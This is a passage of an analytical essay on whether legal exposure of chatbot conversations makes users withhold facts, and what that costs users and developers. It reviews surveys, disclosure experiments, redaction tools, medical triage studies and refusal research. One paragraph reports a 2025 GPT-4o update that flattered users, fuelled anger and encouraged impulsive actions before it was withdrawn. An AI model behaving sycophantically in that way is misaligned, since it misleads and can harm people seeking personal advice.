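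Edwards's estimate of a 5% rise in homicides is the most worrying result for a policy of referral, because it suggests that a rule meant to protect victims could lead to more deaths. But the estimate is surprisingly large. It implies that about one homicide in 21 in the affected states would not have happened without the rule, when many killers probably never saw a therapist. Edwards observed homicides rather than what patients told their therapists, and comparing states can only partly remove the many other influences on crime in the 1980s and 1990s. An earlier survey of therapists, by Daniel Givelber and colleagues in 1984, found little sign that therapists had stopped treating dangerous patients, but it could not count people who never came to therapy.

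Mandatory reporting of partner violence raises the same problem for victims. Some American states require doctors to tell the police when they treat someone injured by a partner, even if the patient objects. Michael Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed 1,218 women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania in 2001. About 56% of those who had recently been abused supported mandatory reporting, compared with 71% of the others.

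Research is divided on whether reporting laws keep victims from seeking help. In a 1999 survey of emergency patients by Debra Houry and colleagues, most said such a law would not make them less likely to seek care. In a 2020 survey of about 2,500 survivors by Carrie Lippy and colleagues, more than a third said they had not asked someone for help because they feared a report. Most of Houry's patients were imagining a situation they had never faced, while Lippy's survivors were describing their own decisions. But Lippy recruited them through a confidential domestic violence hotline, which may attract people who distrust services that report. Both surveys rely on what people said, not on how many injured women sought care before and after a law changed.

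### Abortion searches after *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, which allowed states to ban it. Privacy advocates warned that prosecutors could use women's search histories against them. But Adam Poliak and colleagues found that in the three days after a draft of the ruling leaked that May, Americans searched for abortion pills more than twice as often as expected from earlier trends.

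This does not mean that nobody held back, because the ruling also gave many more people a reason to search. Suppose that 1,000 women in a state look up abortion pills in an ordinary week. After a ban, 3,000 want the information, but 15% of them are too frightened to search for it. The total rises to 2,550, an increase of 155%, while 450 women have kept quiet. (These numbers are invented.) In general,

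searches = people who need the information × share who still dare to search

and a count alone cannot separate the two.

Comparing states that banned abortion with states that did not, as was done for Swedish music, would adjust for national news coverage. It would not separate the effect of fear from the effect of need, because the need for information also rose most where the bans were. Researchers would need a comparison group with the same need and less to fear, or they would have to ask women directly, as interviewers have since done with women who use chatbots for questions about reproductive health. Penney's Wikipedia study was easier to interpret because the Snowden leaks gave readers no new practical need for articles about terrorism.

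### Sanctions for invented citations

In June 2023, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case made news around the world. Other judges have since sanctioned both lawyers and people representing themselves, so there has been plenty of time for the threat of sanctions to deter such filings.

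Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material from AI systems. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of that year. This could suggest that sanctions failed, but the number of decisions depends on much more than how careful people are:

decisions recorded = filings prepared with AI × share with invented citations × share that a court notices and writes about

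Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain invented citations, and courts discuss a quarter of those filings in written rulings. The database gains 50 cases. The next year, people prepare 50,000 filings with AI. Fear of sanctions has made them check their citations, so only 1% of filings contain invented ones, but judges and opposing lawyers are now looking for them, and courts discuss half of those filings in rulings. The database gains 250 cases, five times as many, although the error rate has halved. With different numbers, the same rise could occur while people became more careless.

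A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Newer models may invent fewer citations, so the count could fall even if nobody checked more carefully. Some offenders may also not have known about the sanctions or that chatbots invent cases, so the penalties could not have deterred them. That is more likely for a tenant fighting an eviction alone than for a lawyer whose professional body has warned her repeatedly.

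A better test would take random samples of filings from before and after a court's first well-publicised sanction, check every citation, and compare the change with the change in similar courts that had not yet sanctioned anyone. Filers in both groups of courts would have access to the same improving models, so the difference would better estimate the sanction's effect.

Even that test would miss a chilling effect. Judges punish people for filing unchecked citations, but asking a chatbot for help with a brief is usually lawful. If the tenant reads about the fines and decides not to use a chatbot, she may file a worse defence or none. Neither outcome would appear in Charlotin's database. To find her, researchers would have to look at people who stopped using AI or who never responded to the eviction.

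## Do chatbot users hold back?

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of legal risk on how people use chatbots. To do that, researchers would have to tell a random group of users that courts and police can obtain their conversations, tell the other users nothing about it, and compare what the two groups asked about their own lives. In the closest studies, researchers asked people about their worries, watched small groups use a chatbot, or changed something else about the chatbot, such as whether it claimed to remember users.

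Predictions of a chilling effect are much easier to find than data on whether one occurs. EFF writes that without privacy protections users "would be chilled" in their use of AI for learning and seeking help. A writer in The Nation expects some survivors of sexual assault to avoid chatbots, because a defence lawyer could use a question such as "was this assault?" against them. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, bases a prediction on an earlier study of social media, in which some people posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew researchers were monitoring them. All three predictions are plausible, but none of the sources gives data on chatbot users.

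### Worried users who keep confiding

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users recruited online. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts. They also doubted that their conversations would stay private, with an average agreement of 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100. Yet 47% said they often discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances, 27% sought mental health support and 13% sought legal guidance.

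These figures count everyone who raises a subject, however little they reveal about it, so worry may still be holding people back. The waiter with undeclared tips would be among the 35% even if he asked only how the tax authorities treat tips. The figures also can't show how many more people would have asked about legal problems if they had felt safe. Respondents may not admit to everything they ask, either. They reported much less sexual roleplay than other researchers had found in chat logs, which Tran and colleagues think may reflect a gap between what people say and what they do.

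In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning this was. The researchers randomly varied seven things, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the user had consented. Concern was only 0.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when the recipient was a government agency rather than a hospital, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. It was 0.5 points higher when the purpose was "fighting terrorism" rather than improving the user's experience. Neither difference was statistically significant. If users particularly feared the state, the government agency should have worried them more than the hospital did.

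Respondents were more concerned when nobody had told them about the data collection (2.4 points) and when the conversations still contained identifying details (2.3 points). Even these effects are small, because respondents disliked almost every scenario (average concern was 67). Given the margin of error, a government agency's involvement could matter as much as missing consent.

We can learn little about legal risk from this experiment, because no scenario said that the recipient might use a conversation against the person who wrote it. The researchers also chose the recipient and the purpose independently at random, so a government agency might be personalising advertisements. With seven recipients and eight purposes, only about 160 of the 9,000 ratings would have concerned a government agency fighting terrorism, and the researchers did not analyse that combination.

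In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among parents who used AI, the figure was 43%. DuckDuckGo offers a private AI chat service, so it benefits if people worry about what they have told other companies' chatbots. The finding also does not rule out a chilling effect, because someone can tell a chatbot more than she tells her doctor but less than she would tell it if the conversation were confidential.

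Users guard some kinds of information closely. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. Respondents were very cautious about credit card numbers, social security numbers and phone numbers, but more willing to share their preferences and details of their relationships. This caution is sensible protection against identity theft, but it does much less to reduce record risk. The tenant's landlord already knows her name and address. He doesn't have her remark about the dog and the scratched floor, which doesn't look like sensitive data.

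### Abortion as the exception

The closest evidence on fear of prosecution is in Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues' (2026) *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*. They interviewed 18 people aged 18 to 45 who had asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. They tried to recruit equal numbers from states that ban abortion and states that allow it, and a mix of people with high and low concern about privacy.

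The participants thought chatbots put their privacy at greater risk than search engines, period-tracking apps or healthcare providers did, mainly because chatbots collect so much personal information. They worried about government surveillance, and about criminalisation, harassment and stigma if their conversations got out. Most still accepted these risks in return for useful answers, and many had disclosed sensitive details. Abortion was the main exception, but some were also unwilling to share information about sexually transmitted infections, their sexual orientation or their gender identity.

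Legal risk would produce this pattern, since abortion is the legally most dangerous subject for women in restrictive states. Shame or fear of gossip could also produce part of it, since some participants held back about infections too, and asking about those rarely puts anyone in legal danger. Comparing the two groups of states could help separate the explanations, because women face stigma in both but are more likely to face prosecution where abortion is banned. But each group had only about nine people, chosen for variety rather than to represent the population, so the comparison would not be reliable.

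The study probably missed the most frightened women. Everyone in it had already used a chatbot for this purpose, so women who had avoided doing so were not eligible. The researchers sent 110 invitations and conducted 18 video interviews. They promised confidentiality and offered to take notes instead of recording, but someone afraid of leaving a record of an abortion might still have ignored the invitation.

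Few participants did anything to protect themselves beyond deleting data or disclosing less. Privacy researchers count disclosing less as a protective strategy, and it is often a good one, because a chatbot rarely needs details such as a user's surname. But it is a loss of candour when the user withholds a fact that affects the answer.

University students describe similar behaviour in *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), a study of how they use generative AI. Participants who had concerns often kept using it but changed what they disclosed. One student said, "I don't really ask personal things". The students' concerns were mostly about privacy and academic work rather than the law, but their response suggests that researchers should check whether users leave out details or avoid certain subjects, as well as whether they give up chatbots.

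### Promises to forget and reminders to be careful

If people hold back because a conversation leaves a record, a chatbot that promises to forget should make them more open. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested such a promise on 127 Americans, who each had two short conversations about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember what they said, and to the other half as a companion that would get to know them. One conversation was about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies.

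When loneliness came up in the first conversation, people talking to the forgetful chatbot rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7, against 5.2 for those talking to the companion. When the conversation about hobbies came first, the ratings did not differ significantly.

Greater comfort did not clearly make people more candid. They rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7 with the forgetful chatbot and 6.45 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages are close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. Replies to the forgetful chatbot were also longer, at 84 words against 71, but that difference was not significant either. Honesty ratings can also miss people holding back, because a vague reply can still be honest. One participant who talked to the companion about relationships admitted, "I kept some responses vague".

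The experiment concerned fear of being judged, and no participant had reason to expect a subpoena. It still illustrates why a promise to forget may not reassure someone who does expect one. The researchers stored what participants typed to both chatbots so they could fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read it. Users of the forgetful chatbot had no way to know that their messages were being stored.

 

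A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can encourage people to open up over time. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One participant, whose father had died, described a chatbot that recalled their earlier conversations about grief and told them their feelings made sense. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few avoided voice mode because they thought speaking made it easier to get absorbed and say too much. These accounts support Judge Dominguez Braswell's remark in *Morgan v. V2X* that chatbots invite people to disclose sensitive things, which works against any fear of legal trouble.

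A reminder at the right moment can have the opposite effect. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT to summarise texts, search long documents and draft emails. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the material, and the students did not know that the study was about privacy. In the first session, none of them anonymised anything or used a privacy control.

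In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing such details. It highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with false ones or make them less specific. It also linked to the settings for memory and model training. The students began to protect information, and five used one of the linked settings.

The study can't show how the public treats its own secrets, because it tested ten students who were handling other people's data, though the researchers encouraged them to imagine that the data were theirs. Every student also had the panel in the second session, so practice could explain some of the change. But the study suggests that people sometimes disclose things because they are thinking about the task, without having decided that the risk is worth taking. The panel was designed to ignore health and financial details, so it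 would have prompted the waiter to remove the restaurant's address but not the two years of undeclared tips.

### What people say they would do

One survey did ask about legal risk directly. In October 2025, Kolmogorov Law, a Californian law firm, polled 1,000 adults who had used chatbots, and it publicised the results that December. According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle, 56% had sought legal advice from a chatbot, and half did not know that a court could obtain their conversations by subpoena. Just over half (51%) said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they were told about this risk. A write-up of the survey on the website of the television station KEYT concluded that "behavior changes dramatically" once users know about the risk.

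The poll measured intentions, so it can't support that conclusion. Mentioning a danger before asking about the safer choice also encourages people to pick it, and here the safer choice was the service the sponsor sells. Acting on that choice would require far more from most people than ticking a box. Stated intentions were also a poor guide to whether people call for help at an overdose.

Even people who carried out their intention might keep using the chatbot. Heppner had lawyers and used Claude anyway. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked which questions people would stop asking or which facts they would leave out.

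In this poll, 56% had sought legal advice from a chatbot, more than four times the 13% in Tran and colleagues' survey. Much of the gap may come from the surveys' wording, since the 56% includes anyone who had ever sought such advice, while the 13% includes only people who discussed the subject frequently.

### What providers could measure

Providers have better evidence than any survey because they can count how many people use temporary chats, delete conversations or opt out of model training, and can check whether those numbers changed after people learned about a legal risk. Three events would make useful natural experiments: the May 2025 court order requiring OpenAI to retain conversations, OpenAI's disclosure later that year that it reports some users to the police, and the Heppner ruling in February 2026.

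No provider appears to have published how many people use temporary chats. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* explains that these chats stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that the company does not train its models on them. Neither page gives usage figures.

Surveys offer rough evidence of whether users hold back. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined privacy controls for emotional-support conversations. Of the participants shown an opt-out from model training, 14% had used one in such conversations. Of those shown local-only processing, which keeps the conversation on the user's device, 4% had used it. Deletion and anonymity increased people's willingness to use a chatbot the most. Participants found the training opt-out and local-only processing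 harder to understand, and many were confused about how training works.

Even technically trained users may not think of these controls. In the companion paper *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) asked ten computer science students how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. Before using the panel, three mentioned temporary chats, two deleting their history and two opting out of training. These surveys did not compare people before and after a legal event, so they can't show whether the retention order or Heppner's case led anyone to switch to a private or local model.

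The providers' counts of deleted and temporary chats would need careful interpretation too. A man might delete a conversation to hide it from his wife rather than from the police. A rise in temporary chats could mean that users had become more afraid, or that they had found a way to keep asking. The woman whose father took his tablets twice might take the precaution of opening a temporary chat and still describe exactly what happened.

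Low use of deletion and temporary chats would not prove that people are unafraid. The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that the authorities can ask a provider to preserve data, which defeats both controls. A user who knows this might see little point in using them and not ask the question at all. Opt-outs are also an imperfect measure of what users withhold from training. Christakis compared five major services and found at least two where clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation.

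Providers publicise only total use, which has grown quickly. Tran and colleagues report more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million, and Saha reports more than 800 million that November. The retention order and the news about police reporting clearly did not stop people from joining. But growth this large could hide a considerable chilling effect, just as the 2022 rise in searches for abortion pills could.

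OpenAI's study covered 1.5 million conversations, enough to show which subjects people raise. If such data included dates, it could show whether questions about abortion or tax fell, relative to questions about cooking, after a well-publicised case.

### Ignorance, acceptance or selective silence

People may keep confiding in chatbots because they don't know the risk. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% of respondents realised that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Daily Journal's *The illusion of the confidant* assumes that Heppner, like most users, accepted Anthropic's terms without reading them, and argues that he behaved exactly as the technology encouraged him to.

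Ignorance can't fully explain why people keep talking, because Tran and colleagues' respondents already doubted that their chats would stay private. They seem to have had a general suspicion without knowing who could obtain a conversation or how. If ignorance keeps people talking, they will become more guarded as they hear about more court cases. The existing surveys can't show whether this is happening. Half of Kolmogorov Law's respondents knew about subpoenas in October 2025, compared with a quarter of DuckDuckGo's the following August. Awareness is unlikely to have halved while Heppner's case was in the news. The first poll included only chatbot users, while the second covered adults in general, and the questions probably differed.

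Others may know about the risk and accept it, as most of Kaleva and colleagues' participants said they did. For many questions this is reasonable, because the expected loss is so small. Someone who understands the risk and asks anyway has not been chilled. But people can accept one risk while overlooking another. For example, a woman may not mind a company training its models on her questions, but may not have considered that a prosecutor could read them.

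The third possibility is that people talk freely about most things and stay silent about a few. This best explains the participants who would not discuss abortion, the student who avoids personal questions and the person who gave vague replies about relationships. Chat logs don't show what people chose not to say, and studies that ask people for their logs also miss the conversations they decline to share. For JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, researchers invited 233 people who had used a chatbot to share anonymised conversations about their legal problems. Only 77 did, and the researchers acknowledge that people chose which chats to share. Some of the others may just have found sharing too much trouble, but the most sensitive conversations are probably under-represented.

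People can tell a chatbot a great deal and still withhold things they would say if the conversation were legally protected. This weakens one of Ira Robbins's arguments against a special AI privilege, which is that users already disclose sensitive information to services without one. Writing in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, he also argues that no empirical record shows a need for the privilege. He is right about the lack of evidence, which is also a reason for caution in claiming that the chilling effect is large.

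The three explanations can all apply to the same person. A woman might ask about contraception without knowing that a court could obtain the conversation, ask about fertility treatment because she thinks the answer is worth the risk, and never ask about abortion. Most of the open disclosure that researchers have found probably comes from people who don't know about the risk or accept it. Selective silence best explains the gaps around subjects that people think are legally dangerous, but the evidence comes from a handful of interviews, and nobody has measured how common it is. Researchers could start measuring it by asking users anonymously, right after a conversation, what they decided not to type and why.

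## What does an answer lose when the asker leaves out facts?

A person who worries about the record of a conversation can stay silent, ask vaguely, invent a cover story, such as asking for a friend, or remove the names and keep the relevant facts. The waiter with two years of undeclared cash tips could do any of these. Suppose he knowingly left the tips off his tax returns and the tax office has not contacted him.

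| His response | What he types | What he can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Nothing | Only what he finds in an evening of reading tax guidance |
| Asks vaguely | Do waiters pay tax on cash tips? | That tips are taxable income |
| Invents a cover story | A friend forgot to declare a few months of tips. What should he do? | How to correct an honest mistake |
| Removes names only | The whole story, without the restaurant, the town or his employer | How to correct both years, what the penalties depend on, and why he should see a lawyer first |

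Nothing in the vague question suggests a problem with past years, so the chatbot has no reason to bring them up.

A user who asks about his own taxes as if they were a friend's loses little by that alone, since the friend's tax position can match his exactly. He loses more if he also makes the story more innocent. Someone who forgot to report a few months of tips can usually just correct the return, but someone who left out two years of income on purpose may be admitting an offence by doing the same, so he should talk to a tax lawyer first. That is probably the most valuable advice he could get, and it depends on the fact he is most afraid to type, that the omission was deliberate. It would also lead him to someone whose conversations with him are privileged.

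The restaurant's name doesn't affect what he owes, so the answer loses nothing if he leaves it out. Leaving it out protects him only a little, because his account may still identify him.

### People describing medical problems

The best measurements of how much an incomplete description worsens an answer come from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a patient with everyday symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

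When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions.

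The transcripts show roughly where correct answers were lost. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points were lost at this stage on average. At least another 34 were lost because participants left the condition out of their final answer. Even if incomplete descriptions caused all of the first loss, that would be less than half of the gap. They may also have contributed to the second loss, since a model given little information may list the right condition among wrong ones. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct.

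Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The other nine, or 30% of the sample, did not, although with so few conversations the true share could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly half. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

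Legal fear did not cause these omissions, since the participants were describing invented patients and had nothing to hide. Many probably didn't know which symptoms mattered, and the one person who seems to have withheld something deliberately was testing the model. The study shows how missing facts can affect an answer, but it doesn't measure how often fear makes people leave them out.

Unlike these participants, a frightened asker knows what he left out, so he may realise that the answer doesn't quite fit his case. But he is also less likely than they are to supply the missing fact when the chatbot asks for it.

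### Do newer models ask for what is missing?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human users and 2026 models. Newer models do better on many medical tests, but those tests usually supply the facts, so studies that deliberately withhold them are more relevant here.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Four invented patients opened with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

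Hua and colleagues simulated a patient who thought he had food poisoning but was a diabetic who had skipped his insulin, which can be fatal. When the patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one run out of three. When the researchers then instructed the models to ask questions before giving advice, it came up in none. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. The demonstration was small, with one run for each combination of case, model and instruction, but it suggests that the models had the medical knowledge they needed and missed the danger because they hadn't been told about the insulin.

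Playing down a fact can also change the advice. Hua and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's health product by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were about 12 times higher when the description included family or friends making light of the symptoms, though the margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 37 times. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The waiter also plays down a fact when he says a few months instead of two years.

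Outside medicine, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions before and after removing the detail that identified what the question was about. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Without that detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, which kept the share of wrong answers from rising. But when they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% when they had the full question.

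Models differ considerably in how readily they ask for missing facts. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test based on reports of patient safety incidents, the Claude and GPT-5.5 models and most of the Gemini models asked roughly one question per case with a missing fact, while models specialised in medicine almost never asked. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models usually recognise that a problem lacks information but struggle to identify which information they need.

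Better questions from the chatbot would help someone who had forgotten a symptom or thought it unimportant. They would help the waiter less, because if the chatbot asks whether he left out his tips on purpose, he has to make the decision he was trying to avoid, and even a refusal to answer becomes part of the record.

### Removing personal details before sending

Legal risk would do people little harm if they could remove the sensitive details from a question and still get the same answer. Researchers have built tools that remove these details automatically, and their tests can help check whether the answers stay the same.

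In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) used two language models. A small one on the user's computer rewrites the question without the private details and sends it to a stronger model online. The small model then uses the reply and the original question to write the final answer. They tested this on 237 questions that people had asked ChatGPT, mostly about job applications, business and emails. Another language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one the user had originally received.

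With the full questions, the online model passed this test 88.2% of the time. Simply blacking out the private details reduced that to 77.2%. PAPILLON reached 85.5%, while passing on 7.5% of the private details. The small model scored 81.5% by itself, so a user who sent nothing to a provider would have lost only about seven points. (The conversation could still be on the computer if police searched it.)

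*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) offers better evidence for the objection. The researchers used an automated search to find the most private version of each question that still produced an equally useful answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details in everyday questions and make another 8.6% more general, for example by replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S." Only 5.7% had to stay unchanged, compared with 69.7% for a much smaller model. More capable models therefore seem to let people reveal less without making the answer less useful.

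But the search identified unnecessary details by comparing each answer with the answer to the full question, which required sending every detail first. Users who want to withhold facts can't do that. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict in advance which details were unnecessary, the models did poorly and usually kept more than they needed to. A person who isn't an expert may do no better. The waiter doesn't know that the answer depends on whether he acted knowingly, which is part of what he needs to find out.

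The details in these tests also mostly differed from those that create legal risk. They were largely names, places, dates and email addresses, which identify a person but rarely affect the advice. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, looked at whole statements about a person's life, such as an illness or a debt. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and scored the results with a model that rates answers.

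The loss depended on what the user wanted. Removing financial details from a request for general information slightly improved the answer's score, but answers that had to solve a problem relied heavily on those details.

Liu and colleagues also replaced true statements with invented ones, roughly as a cover story does. When the model carried out a concrete task, a false health detail did far more damage than a missing one, because the model built its answer on it. For financial problems, an invented figure worked slightly better than a missing one, since the model could at least show the calculation. The waiter could redo such a calculation with his real income, but he couldn't repair advice that assumed he had made an honest mistake. These scores are only a rough guide, because the rating model did not check whether the advice was right, and the 1,920 statements were spread over 42 combinations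 of task and subject.

Whole statements are also harder to hide. Even when Liu and colleagues set their tool to favour privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements remained in the prompt. PAPILLON let through only slightly fewer in the same test, compared with 7.5% in the test reported in its own paper.

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that deleting words gives users a false sense of safety, because the rest of the text can still reveal a lot. Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence against this. When they had other models guess the deleted details from the remaining text, the guesses were right less than 8% of the time. In the waiter's question, anyone could see that he had evaded tax, even though nobody could work out which restaurant he meant. Deletion can therefore protect names and other identifying details, but it doesn't solve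 the problem when the dangerous fact is also the one that determines the answer.

### Leaving out the reason for asking

The reason for a question can matter as much as the facts, because it affects whether a chatbot answers at all. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the lethal dose of a painkiller, and that ten of them mean to hurt someone. If nobody gives a reason, the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 1 in 100. Now suppose that 600 of the others truthfully explain themselves. The dangerous ten are then among the 400 who gave no reason, so the chance for each of those is 1 in 40. A cautious chatbot might refuse them all, including 390 people who only wanted to keep their reasons private. If the dangerous ten invent reasons too, an explanation is weaker evidence of good intentions, and the nurse who tells the truth about her patient is less likely to be believed. (These numbers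 are invented.)

Language models respond to what a user seems to intend. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks whether the user seems harmless or hostile and predicts refusals. When the researchers shifted the activity towards "harmless", the model refused significantly less often, although it still refused some requests. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's apparent gender. Because the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, the experiment can't show how much difference typing "I'm a nurse" makes.

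Anyone measuring this loss would have to ask each version of the question many times, because the same model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to study how refusals affect users, comparing nearly identical prompts in public chat logs from 15 models. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue using the chatbot. For the rest, he found no clear effect. In one case, refusals seemed to increase use, which Kireyev traced to users retrying the request.

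A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by giving a partial answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate responses to questions asked for various reasons. General information without practical details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the asker's actual motive made almost no difference to the ratings. General information would satisfy someone who was curious about painkillers, but it would be little use to the woman whose father took his heart tablets twice, because she needs the practical details. If she pretends to be a nurse to get them, the chatbot may assume that her father is already in hospital and not tell her to call an ambulance.

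Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. A mental health professional in the study looked at a refused request about where to find methamphetamine and said she would ask what the person was seeking. She suggested that a landlord might have offered to waive the person's rent in exchange for the drug. Someone in that position needs help with housing and possibly protection from the landlord, but explaining this to a chatbot would mean putting in writing a plan to obtain illegal drugs for somebody else.

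## What do developers stop seeing when users hold back?

If the waiter with two years of undeclared income asks only whether tips are taxable, he gets a poorer answer, and the company that runs the chatbot can't see that someone in his position came for help or whether the chatbot would have told him to find a lawyer. Providers use conversations, ratings and complaints to catch misuse, find harms that nobody predicted, measure what people use chatbots for, and train new models. Users can withhold this data by not asking, asking vaguely, or opting out of sharing it, and the damage depends on which they do.

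### Catching misuse and finding harms

A misuse scanner can't flag a conversation that never took place, and it may miss a vague one. Opting out of training hides much less from developers. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers can still have people read conversations for safety, quality, abuse enforcement or support. OpenAI may review even temporary chats for abuse.

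Unknown harms are harder to find because researchers have to notice a pattern before they can build a scanner for it. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. A classifier can only use what people typed. If a man chats all night but never mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends, his conversation may look like ordinary companionship. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a 28-day experiment with 981 people, which helps because neither method depends on users confiding in the chatbot.

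Real use can expose faults that testing misses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, after watching early use and feedback. The company also admitted that it had only recently recognised how many people turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users who fear a record of what they ask have the most reason to avoid those conversations, where a model that encourages impulsive actions can do serious harm.

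Researchers outside the companies depend even more on people's willingness to share. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage delusions, draws on 391,562 messages, but its 589 distinct conversation histories come from only 18 people. If a few of them had refused, the test might have lost whole types of behaviour. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users had published through links, and notes that people probably share the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. Users are unlikely to publish a conversation about an unpaid tax bill.

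Complaints can also reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found gaps between the risks users report and those researchers study. Unreliable answers were the most common complaint. But someone who got bad advice about hidden income can't easily complain in public without explaining why she asked. The researchers also started from top-ranking posts, so they may have missed complaints that few people could relate to.

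### How missing conversations distort an average

Selection bias arises when the people missing from the data differ from those who remain. Suppose a provider wants to know what share of conversations concern some harm, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Let Y be 1 for a conversation about the harm and 0 for any other, and let r be the chance that the provider gets to see the conversation. The average of Y among the conversations it sees is the mean of r × Y divided by the mean of r. The covariance of r and Y, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is the mean of r × Y minus the product of their two means. Putting these together gives

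observed mean − true mean = Cov(r, Y) / mean of r

If users hold back equally on every subject, the covariance is zero and the observed share is correct, even if many conversations never happen. If they hold back more about the harm, the covariance is negative and the observed share is too low.

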